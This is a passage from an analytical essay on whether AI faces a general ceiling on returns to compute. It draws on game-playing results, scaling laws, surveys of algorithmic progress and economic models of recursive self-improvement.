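A model can also use more compute on one attempt by reasoning for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gains from this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The charts plot AIME scores against the logarithm of compute. By his reading, raising the score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute, while the same improvement from reinforcement learning would have taken about 10,000 times as much training compute.

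This argument concerns cost, not a ceiling. On such a straight line, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds about 15. Ord also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models reason for longer. A developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In Hex, more training could replace search during play, but here it leads to more compute during use.

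Later measurements partly support Ord's figure of 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The straight lines that Cheng and colleagues fitted in 2026 rise by 13 points per tenfold increase for the maths-only model on the 2024 AIME questions, and by 22 points for the model that also trained on programming. On the 2025 questions, they rise by 9 and 11 points. These figures are close to Ord's, although the models, recipes and range of compute differ. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Meta in which its Muse Spark model's training scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

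Khatri and colleagues' curves look quite different. At a steepness of 1.92, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about four times as much compute, but the gains then almost stop. These percentages measure the distance between the starting level and the ceiling, not test scores, so they aren't directly comparable with Ord's figures. But the curves show that reinforcement learning can improve quickly at first and then level off, rather than rising slowly and steadily. In that case, a straight line would underestimate the early gains and overestimate the later ones.

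Recent evidence on inference is scarcer. In Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet test, the untrained Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems with one attempt and 34% with 1,024, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. This doesn't test Ord's figure of 30 points, because repeated attempts aren't the same as longer reasoning, but the compute needed for further gains grows in a similar way.

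Ord's argument also explains why gains from reinforcement learning could seem to require little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised its total training compute by about a third, and a hundred times as much would have made the total about 4.6 times as large.

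## Whether the game results support a general ceiling

Ord's figures for reasoning models look like many of the results from games: compute has to multiply for performance to rise by a fixed amount. Several writers have used this pattern, often with chess as the main example, to argue about the future of AI as a whole. An argument from games to a general ceiling would go like this:

1. In games, each doubling of compute buys less improvement than the one before.
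2. Games are a fair sample of what compute can buy.
3. The pattern comes from the problems, not from the programs people have written to solve them.
4. Returns to compute are therefore limited in AI generally.

Ed Felten, David Thorstad and Toby Ord have each defended a claim similar to part of this argument, but none of them concludes that AI has a general ceiling.

### Felten on chess and the singularity

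Felten, a computer scientist, wrote about chess in January 2018 in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was questioning the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that this would "unquestionably" happen once a machine could far surpass people at every intellectual activity.

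Felten's evidence was a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings, which had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Computing power grew exponentially over that time and so, he wrote, did the performance of the algorithms. Machine design might follow the same pattern. If a machine's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm,

dI/dt = k · log I

then after a time T it is roughly proportional to T · log T. Letting the process run twice as long gives only a little more than twice the result, so there is no explosion, but there is no ceiling either. Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, though he added that we can't know for sure.

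Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten replied that anyone can make linear growth exponential by exponentiating the measure, so the choice should depend on which measure is more natural. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI. Another reader answered that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

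In the same post, Felten argues that chess programs were close to perfect play. A player that makes a mistake on 1% of moves and plays 50 moves per game would play about half its games without a mistake. Even against a perfect opponent, it would score half the points in those games, for a total score of at least 25%, which puts it within about 200 rating points of perfect play. Using research by Ken Regan, Felten put perfect play at a rating of about 3,600 and Stockfish at about 3,400, and he expected ratings to flatten within a few years.

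Stockfish 8 was the latest release at the time, and Computer Chess Index now rates version 18 at 348 points above it in one-minute games. The two rating scales aren't directly comparable, but a gain that large makes 3,600 look too low. In any case, perfect play is a task limit in one game, and Felten did not claim it shows a limit elsewhere.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten describes a limit that would apply more widely. Many AI systems, such as those that recognise faces, give answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose people get 5% of the answers wrong, and an AI system that has just matched them halves its error rate every year. Within three years it makes seven-eighths of the possible improvement, and further progress then adds almost no value per answer. This limits the value of a single answer, but not the length of task that a system can complete. Felten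 also notes that a better solution to one task may help with others.

### Thorstad on the rate of growth

Thorstad, a philosopher, gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will become vastly more intelligent than people through a long period of exponential or faster growth. The game results support one of them. Thorstad writes that exponential growth in computing capacity has brought at best linear gains in almost any measure of performance. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that many people would find it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites advocates of the singularity who think he is using the wrong measures to find others that consistently rise exponentially.

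His conclusion is about how fast intelligence grows and who has the burden of proof. He says his reasons don't make a singularity physically impossible.

Another of his reasons does involve a true ceiling. If a programmer can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work by a factor of s but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

This never reaches 10, however large s becomes. But 10 is a limit of the method, because a new algorithm might not need the slow tenth.

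### Exponentially costly or capped

Ord applies a similar argument to language models in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training compute as the model before. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving the loss requires about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord concludes that the returns to scaling are predictable but poor.

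How poor the return on compute looks depends partly on which loss counts as the goal. The factor of a million treats zero loss as the goal. Gundlach and colleagues' curve for transformers has a floor of 1.9, and halving the loss above that floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute, which is still a large increase.

Returns to compute can diminish steeply without reaching a ceiling. On a logarithmic curve, every level of performance takes a finite amount of compute, so a developer whose compute budget quadrupled every year would make steady progress indefinitely. If the curve had a ceiling, the compute required would grow without limit as performance approached it. Kaplan and colleagues' power law has no ceiling, and the compute it requires rises more slowly than exponentially. Ord doesn't claim that progress will stop. He notes that the financial returns may justify the costs, and that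 the human mind shows better-scaling methods are possible, since it learns without an entire internet of data.

Projections from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) show how easily diminishing returns can be mistaken for a ceiling. A model with a $10 million computing budget wrote programs that passed their tests about 65% of the time, and one with $100 million passed about 75%. The projection was about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. The failure rate therefore falls from 25% to 20% between $100 million and $1 billion, then halves over the next thousandfold increase, so each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. These numbers don't imply a ceiling below 100%. People had already passed the projected rates by using existing models more inventively.

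### Five areas of computing

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* provides the broadest evidence for the pattern. Thompson, Ge and Manso collected data on the performance and computing power of successive systems in chess, Go and three practical applications, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Area | Measure of performance | Data points | Change per tenfold increase in compute | Variation explained |
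|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Average temperature error | 22 | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Average temperature error | 18 | −0.30 °F | 73% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

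In all five areas, steady gains went with exponential growth in compute. Compute statistically accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, though the researchers say that its share implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use it. They argue that compute does cause improvement, because engineers test this before buying bigger machines and owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. That is good evidence that compute helps, but not that it helps by the amounts in the table. In Hippke's experiment, the old chess program Rebel 6 gained only about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half the figure for chess as a whole.

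Some of the other results are weak too. The five protein-folding systems include AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differ in much more than compute. The oil result covers only BP, because the researchers dropped two other companies for lack of data and a third for implausible records. They estimated the gain of 43 points after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year over the same period, so the effects of the two trends are hard to separate.

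None of the five areas showed a cap, but the researchers fitted straight lines and power laws, which have no ceiling. Some of the lines must bend eventually, because three of the measures have natural limits. If the straight-line trends continued, a protein-folding system that scored 90 would pass the maximum of 100 within two more tenfold increases in compute. The average error of a three-day weather forecast, which was 3.0 °F in 2017, would reach zero after about a billionfold increase. But small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time, so some forecasting error will probably always remain. These limits come from the tasks and measures, and the results don't show how far short of them today's methods would stop improving.

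### Are games a fair sample?

Thompson, Ge and Manso make it harder to dismiss the pattern as peculiar to board games. But they chose areas that depend heavily on computing, where people kept buying more of it, so they left out problems that a cheap computer already solves completely and problems where more compute never helped.

Games differ from most other work in that the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a perfect player has nothing left to learn. Some of these differences make compute unusually useful. A Go program can keep producing new practice games by playing itself, while a language model has only so much human text to learn from. Other differences make compute look less useful than it is. An Elo rating measures success against opponents, and when both players are very good, a game may still end in a draw after one of them has improved. Most work has no opponent,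 and a small improvement in a drug or a bridge design may be worth a great deal.

Most work also comes in many separate pieces. Ten times the compute may make one chess move only slightly better, but it can run ten copies of a program on ten different problems. Tom Davidson and a co-author wrote a paper in reply to recent sceptics. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about the paper, a commenter objected that AI models need exponentially more compute for linear gains in accuracy, so twice the compute shouldn't count as twice as many AI researchers. The co-author replied that copies of a researcher would work on different tasks in parallel, not try to answer one question more accurately.

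The commenter answered that identical copies share the same blind spots, so a large company staffed by them would suffer from groupthink. Both points seem right. Copies can complete ten times as many independent tasks, but a thousand similar attempts may not help much with a single hard problem. The chess and Go experiments are closer to the second case.

### Problems or programs?

If the game alone caused the shrinking gains, different programs playing at the same level should gain about the same amount from extra compute. In Hippke's tests, doubling Stockfish 8's compute raised its rating from about 2,440 to 2,716, while Rebel 6 needed about a 200-fold increase for a similar gain from a similar level. The ratings are rough, but the errors are too small to explain that difference.

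Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, written for the research group AI Impacts, made a similar comparison between programs and people. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware. For people, she estimated that a doubling in brain size would be worth about 300:

1. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
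2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a brain twice as large would go with an intelligence about two standard deviations higher.
3. One standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of the differences in skill, two standard deviations of intelligence add about 300 points.

If this is right, human thinking about chess gains far more from extra hardware than chess programs do, and the programs' poor returns are not caused by chess itself. But the estimate is very rough, as Grace says. The correlation may partly reflect other causes, such as childhood nutrition, which affects both brain size and test results. The calculation also extrapolates from ordinary differences in brain size to a doubling, which is far outside the normal range. In the last step, "half" could mean half of the statistical variance, which would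 give about 400 points.

The figure for programs is no more reliable, since 30 to 60 points is typical only of some programs at some speeds. Stockfish 8 gained 200 to 335 points from each of its early doublings, about as much as Grace's estimate for brains. A bigger brain also differs from a faster program because it learns with more neurons for decades, so a closer comparison might be with a larger network that has had more training. In Jones's Hex experiments, doubling the training compute added about 150 points.

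### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out a version of the argument in which self-improvement hits a ceiling, although he doesn't accept it. Suppose an AI system puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gains only log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

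Yudkowsky replies that returns to thinking don't follow any "single grand law". A fixed chess program gains rating points steadily as its compute grows exponentially. But chipmakers' exponentially growing research budgets have produced exponential growth in processing power. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Science may be a worse case than chess, since he suspects that exponentially more research has brought only a constant amount of progress per year. He argues that all of these can be true at once because they involve different kinds of investment, and that nobody should assume AI will follow any one of them. He would rather work out what causes each curve and ask whether the same causes apply to AI.

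This is a good objection to treating games as a fair sample, but some of the contrast comes from the units. Transistor operations per second grow exponentially, but so would chess skill if players used Felten's exponentiated ratings. The objection also applies to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion on the grounds that one of the more favourable cases resembles AI. Yudkowsky expects one, but he relies on his own model of the causes, which he says makes only vague qualitative predictions.

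### What current systems show

By 2026, two measures allowed a more direct test on language models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve as capability rises past difficulty. A hard benchmark is much like a strong opponent in chess, and the index, like Elo, has no maximum. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest index score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

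The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

Linear growth in Elo ratings and exponential growth in METR's time horizon may describe the same progress. METR assumes that a system's chance of success follows an S-curve in the logarithm of task length, so the logarithm of the horizon is the counterpart of an Elo rating, and the horizon itself is the counterpart of Felten's exponentiated version. METR's measure meets Thorstad's challenge to find one that rises exponentially, though he could reply that it only exponentiates a linear measure. But hours of work are a natural unit for someone who wants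 work done, arguably more natural than points on an index.

Both measures have problems. The index depends on which benchmarks it includes and shares their faults, and developers may train models to do well on popular ones. METR mostly uses software tasks with results that are easy to check, so the horizon may not apply to messier work. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and in May METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best systems have already reached 16 hours, so a slowdown beyond that could be hard to see.

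Neither measure isolates the effect of compute, which is a bigger problem for the question of a ceiling. Each new model differs from the last in training method and data as well as compute. Ord quotes estimates from Epoch AI that training compute grew 4× a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. Together these give 12× annual growth in effective compute, and training compute accounts for somewhat over half of that growth on a log scale. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table is based on the assumptions that compute kept growing 4× a year, that the index rose 14 points a year and that the horizon doubled every 89 days.

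| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms | Index points per doubling of effective compute | Growth in time horizon per doubling of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 4.1× |
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 5.3 | 2.9× |
| 3× (estimate quoted by Ord) | 3.9 | 2.2× |
| 10× (guess by Epoch AI's writer) | 2.6 | 1.7× |

The horizon grows slightly faster than effective compute if algorithms improve 3× a year, but more slowly if they improve 10× a year. The same data can therefore look like increasing or diminishing returns, depending on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which nobody knows well. The table also leaves out the extra compute that newer systems use while they work.

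One argument that returns diminish is that the index rises by a roughly constant amount each year while compute multiplies, as ratings did in chess. If budgets stopped growing, much of that progress would probably stop too. But neither measure has clearly flattened, which is a reason to doubt that a ceiling is near. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best index score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This makes a general ceiling just above the models of early 2024 unlikely. There could still be one above today's models, since the Connect Four networks also improved steadily until they had almost reached perfect play.

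## Whether new algorithms can be counted on when a ceiling binds

A ceiling on today's methods would matter less if researchers could always replace them. The argument that they can has three premises:

1. Past plateaus came from particular methods, not from the problems.
2. Later methods went past those plateaus.
3. When the next plateau comes, researchers will find a successor in time and at an affordable cost.

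If all three hold, no plateau is permanent. Go fits the first two well, since programs with neural networks became far stronger than the playout-based programs of 2010. But the first two don't hold for every problem, and the third is a prediction.

### How a plateau gets its label

A plateau can look the same whether the method or the task causes it, and researchers often learn that the method was the cause only when another method passes the plateau. A list of known method limits therefore consists mostly of plateaus that have already been passed. The list would look much the same whether new methods passed nine plateaus in ten or one in ten.

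Some plateaus on such a list may never have been ceilings. For example, Kim and colleagues' new recipes got below a floor of 3.43, but that floor may have been an artifact of the curve fit.

Other plateaus are permanent. For sorting a list, a short calculation gives the limit. A million items can be in 1,000,000! different orders (1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 1,000,000). Comparing two items has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.49 million, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, an old method that sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, never needs more than about 18.95 million. No future comparison method can reduce that maximum by more than about 2.4%. Programmers can do better only when the problem is easier, for example when the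 items are whole numbers from a small range and a program can count how often each one occurs.

### Problems without a successor

Measuring how often algorithms improve requires choosing the problems without first looking at the results. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) took the problems that 57 computer-science textbooks treat as important and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, one for each problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

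One of the successes is a method for finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to n³ for a list of n numbers. Researchers reduced this to n², then n log n, and by 1982 to n. For a million numbers, this cut the number of steps by a factor of about a trillion. The growth rate can't be reduced further, because any algorithm has to read every number at least once.

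Few families did as well. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and just under half showed little or no gain even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm's number of steps grew exponentially with problem size and researchers found a way to avoid that. The table compares the algorithms' improvement with that of computer hardware.

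| Size of the problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement per year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Algorithmic improvements matter more on larger problems, because an algorithm whose step count grows more slowly with problem size saves more steps there. But even at a problem size of a billion, most algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware.

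The survey doesn't show how many of the stalled families had reached a true limit. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some already had optimal algorithms, while others had received little attention or remained too hard at these sizes. They also found that researchers improved 34% of the families known by then in the 1970s, and that the share fell in later decades. Progress may have slowed because the easy ideas ran out, or because researchers turned to approximate algorithms, which the survey leaves out.

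Approximation is often a good way round a limit. The travelling salesman problem, for example, means finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Guaranteeing the shortest route can be infeasible for as few as 100 cities, but a delivery company can manage with one that is nearly the shortest. Machine learning methods produce approximate answers anyway, so the share of stalled families is a poor estimate of how many AI methods will stall. That share still counts against the second premise, because it shows that many important problems have gone decades without a successor of this kind.

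### How long a successor takes

The evidence in Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) is more favourable. In the areas she studied, gains from better software were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs by about one stone a year for three decades (strength is measured by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game). Hardware seemed to account for around half the progress in both. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which covers many planning and scheduling problems, had doubled in speed each year from better software alone. Over two decades, the largest number that anyone had split into its prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but computing power grew 10,000-fold in the same period, and Grace could not tell how much of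 the progress came from algorithms.

Grace warns that people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. One example is satisfiability, where a program looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a set of logical conditions. In competitions, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, while surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress.

Grace found fairly smooth improvement on a scale of years, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large but infrequent jumps. The two results are compatible because Grace looked mostly at the performance of whole programs, which can combine many small changes, while Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in the worst-case growth rate. Steady improvement in whole programs doesn't guarantee that a ceiling will rise. Sometimes a small change is enough to raise it, as when Khatri and colleagues reduced rounding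 errors, but raising the ceiling in Go required a new way of evaluating positions.

Sherry and Thompson's figures suggest that a larger change can take decades. If the best algorithm for a problem took n³ steps, there was a 1.55% chance per year that someone would reduce this to n². At that rate, the chance of success within ten years is about 14%, and it takes 44 years to reach 50%. Going from n² to n had a 0.5% chance per year, or about 5% in ten years. These averages include problems that few people worked on. AI companies would put far more effort into getting past a plateau that was costing them money, so they might succeed much sooner, but they couldn't use these averages to predict when.

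A successor can also exist for decades before it is useful. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened with neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained why the simple networks of the time couldn't learn certain very easy functions, and mentioned adding layers as a possible remedy. Researchers largely abandoned the field because their computers were too slow. Hardware became about 50,000 times faster over the following decades, and moving neural networks onto graphics chips then made them run more than 35 times faster again by 2012.

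In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify what is in a photograph. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that the team got about 15% error "when everyone else gets 25%". He called the winning method "my good old convolutional net", sped up so that it could train in about a week on a single machine. A new algorithm did replace the older ones, but a lack of compute had been the main obstacle to using it.

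### New methods that need more compute

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that this pattern runs through 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but the program later plateaus. A breakthrough then comes from a simpler, more general method that uses much more computation. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with compute.

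A simulation by Thompson and colleagues shows how built-in knowledge can produce a plateau. Only ten of its 1,000 factors affect the outcome. An expert's model includes nine of those ten and one irrelevant factor. A flexible model considers all 1,000, with a penalty that pushes most of their estimated effects to zero. The expert's model predicts better with little data. As data increases, its accuracy levels off because more data can't make up for the missing factor, and the flexible model overtakes it.

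However, flexibility increases the data and computation a model needs. A model given only the ten factors that mattered reached a certain accuracy with 15 observations. The flexible model needed 175, or 1,500 without the penalty, and it used far more computation.

If Sutton is right, a new algorithm often gets past a plateau by putting more compute to use. That helps a developer who has spare compute and a method that no longer benefits from it, but it is much less helpful to one who can't afford more compute.

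The evidence from games is more mixed than Sutton's account suggests. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel 6 with about 1/800 of the compute, so new methods can save compute as well as use it. It did so partly by searching more selectively, which is quite different from brute force. Search and learning also haven't scaled without limit in practice. Monte Carlo Go programs kept making the same mistakes with more search, and Khatri and colleagues' longest training run levelled off.

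### The price of keeping the same method

Thompson and colleagues also estimated how much compute it would take to keep improving results with deep learning, the method that won in 2012. They gathered results from 1,058 papers in five areas, including image recognition and translation. On ImageNet, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute, with a margin of error from 128 to about 15,000 times.

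Their theoretical minimum for this kind of model is much lower:

1. The error can fall no faster than one over the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times as much data.
2. The number of parameters has to grow in step with the data, so it also rises fourfold.
3. Training compute is proportional to data times parameters, so it rises at least 4 × 4 = 16 times.

The gap between 16 and 512 suggested that better algorithms could save a great deal of compute. The researchers projected that without them, cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much compute and cost around $100 billion. Another formula that fitted the data about as well put the cost at $10¹⁹, so the estimate is very uncertain. They expected developers to make deep learning much more efficient, move to other methods or stop improving rather than pay either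 amount.

They also estimated that three years of better algorithms had helped as much as ten times the compute would have. At that pace, algorithms alone would supply the factor of 100,000 in 15 years. But the estimate may describe ordinary models better than the best ones, and Thompson and colleagues note that this progress may itself have depended on growing compute.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, makes the dependence on efficiency explicit. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of energy every year, and the useful computation it gets from each unit of energy doubles β times a year. After t years, the total compute available has grown by a factor of

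G = 1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β · ln 2)

If the loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −κ, the share of it that remains is G^(−κ). Lu uses κ = 0.063, which gives these results:

| Efficiency doublings per year | Loss above the floor after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 50% |

The last row uses one doubling of efficiency every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Without any doublings, progress nearly stops in the second decade, even though the curve has no plateau above its floor. Efficiency here includes gains from chips, number formats and system design as well as algorithms.

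Lu calls repeated doublings of efficiency a requirement, but that holds only if the developer can't keep increasing its budget, and developers have kept increasing theirs. The paper also interprets existing scaling laws without adding new data. It shows how much efficiency steady progress would need, but gives no reason to expect the doublings on time. The doublings also wouldn't lower the floor, because in the formula they only speed up the approach to it.

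### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's change of direction in 2025 can look like a new method arriving just as the old one plateaued. GPT-4.5 was mainly a product of larger pre-training, whereas GPT-5, released that August, relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI may have made the change because pre-training was approaching a ceiling, perhaps as new text ran short. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) supports part of this explanation, describing reasoning models as less constrained by the supply of training data and able to keep improving mainly through more computation.

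Cost could explain the change just as well. Suppose that a developer uses 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the ratio Khatri and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and can afford about a third more compute in total. It has two options:

- It can do about a third more pre-training. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, that lowers the loss by about 1.4%.
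- It can do ten times as much reinforcement learning. By Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, that adds about 15 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition.

Loss and competition scores aren't directly comparable, but most developers would probably choose the second option even if pre-training had no ceiling.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute only while it uses much less compute than pre-training. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute makes the total 5.5 times as large. If Shen and colleagues' results for small chess models carry over to language models, better pre-training also raises the ceiling on later reinforcement learning, so developers would have a reason to return to pre-training.

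OpenAI's change of direction is weak evidence that a new method got it past a ceiling, because the company could also have changed direction if further pre-training cost too much for what it added. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need the results of successive pre-training runs. Near a ceiling, the latest runs would improve by less than the earlier trend predicted. If price was the reason, they would stay on the trend.

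### Whether research needs compute too

All three premises assume a supply of new ideas. If researchers need ever more compute to test those ideas, a shortage of compute could cause a plateau and delay the new algorithms that could end it.

In the blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson considered the possibility that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the hardware to explore most of them. As computers improve, researchers can try more ideas, and some beat the best existing algorithm. This would explain why algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates. It can also be tested. Individual processors had stopped getting much faster, but computers kept gaining more of them, so if the explanation is right, algorithms that spread their work over many processors should have kept improving at the old rate.

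Experiments use a lot of compute today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Some experiments have to be large, since methods that look good at small scale can fail at large scale.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, and AI systems supply ten times as much research labour while compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite), research output rises 5.5-fold. At σ = 1, it rises 3.2-fold. At σ = 0, research needs both in fixed proportions, so output doesn't rise.

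Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies with two models and got opposite answers. In the basic model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was near zero. Their data on wages and research compute were limited, so the choice between the models matters more than either estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't settle the matter, because its model by design leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

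Past progress in algorithms also took more and more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever-increasing effort. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. Had both stayed constant, the efficiency of algorithms would probably have grown more slowly.

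AI systems could change this by doing more of the research themselves. The same paper asks how much they would have to contribute for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. Its rough calculation uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index:

1. To raise the index by one point, developers need algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
2. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more effort.
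3. The process can therefore sustain itself only if each extra index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the effect on productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). That is below the threshold, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

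Even then, the acceleration might not last. If the code that runs a calculation already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. AI systems may also be good at improving some parts of training and poor at others. If half the cost comes from a part they can't improve, eliminating the other half only halves the cost of training, much as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm with a slow tenth.

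Forecasters disagree about how likely a lasting acceleration is. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns a different event, which could happen without a lasting acceleration if each new generation still needed more chips.

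Money could relieve the shortage. Better AI systems earn more, which pays for more chips and data, and these help produce better systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws on work by Tom Davidson and colleagues to show that this funding loop can strengthen the one that runs through research. The funding loop also depends on how fast companies can build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.
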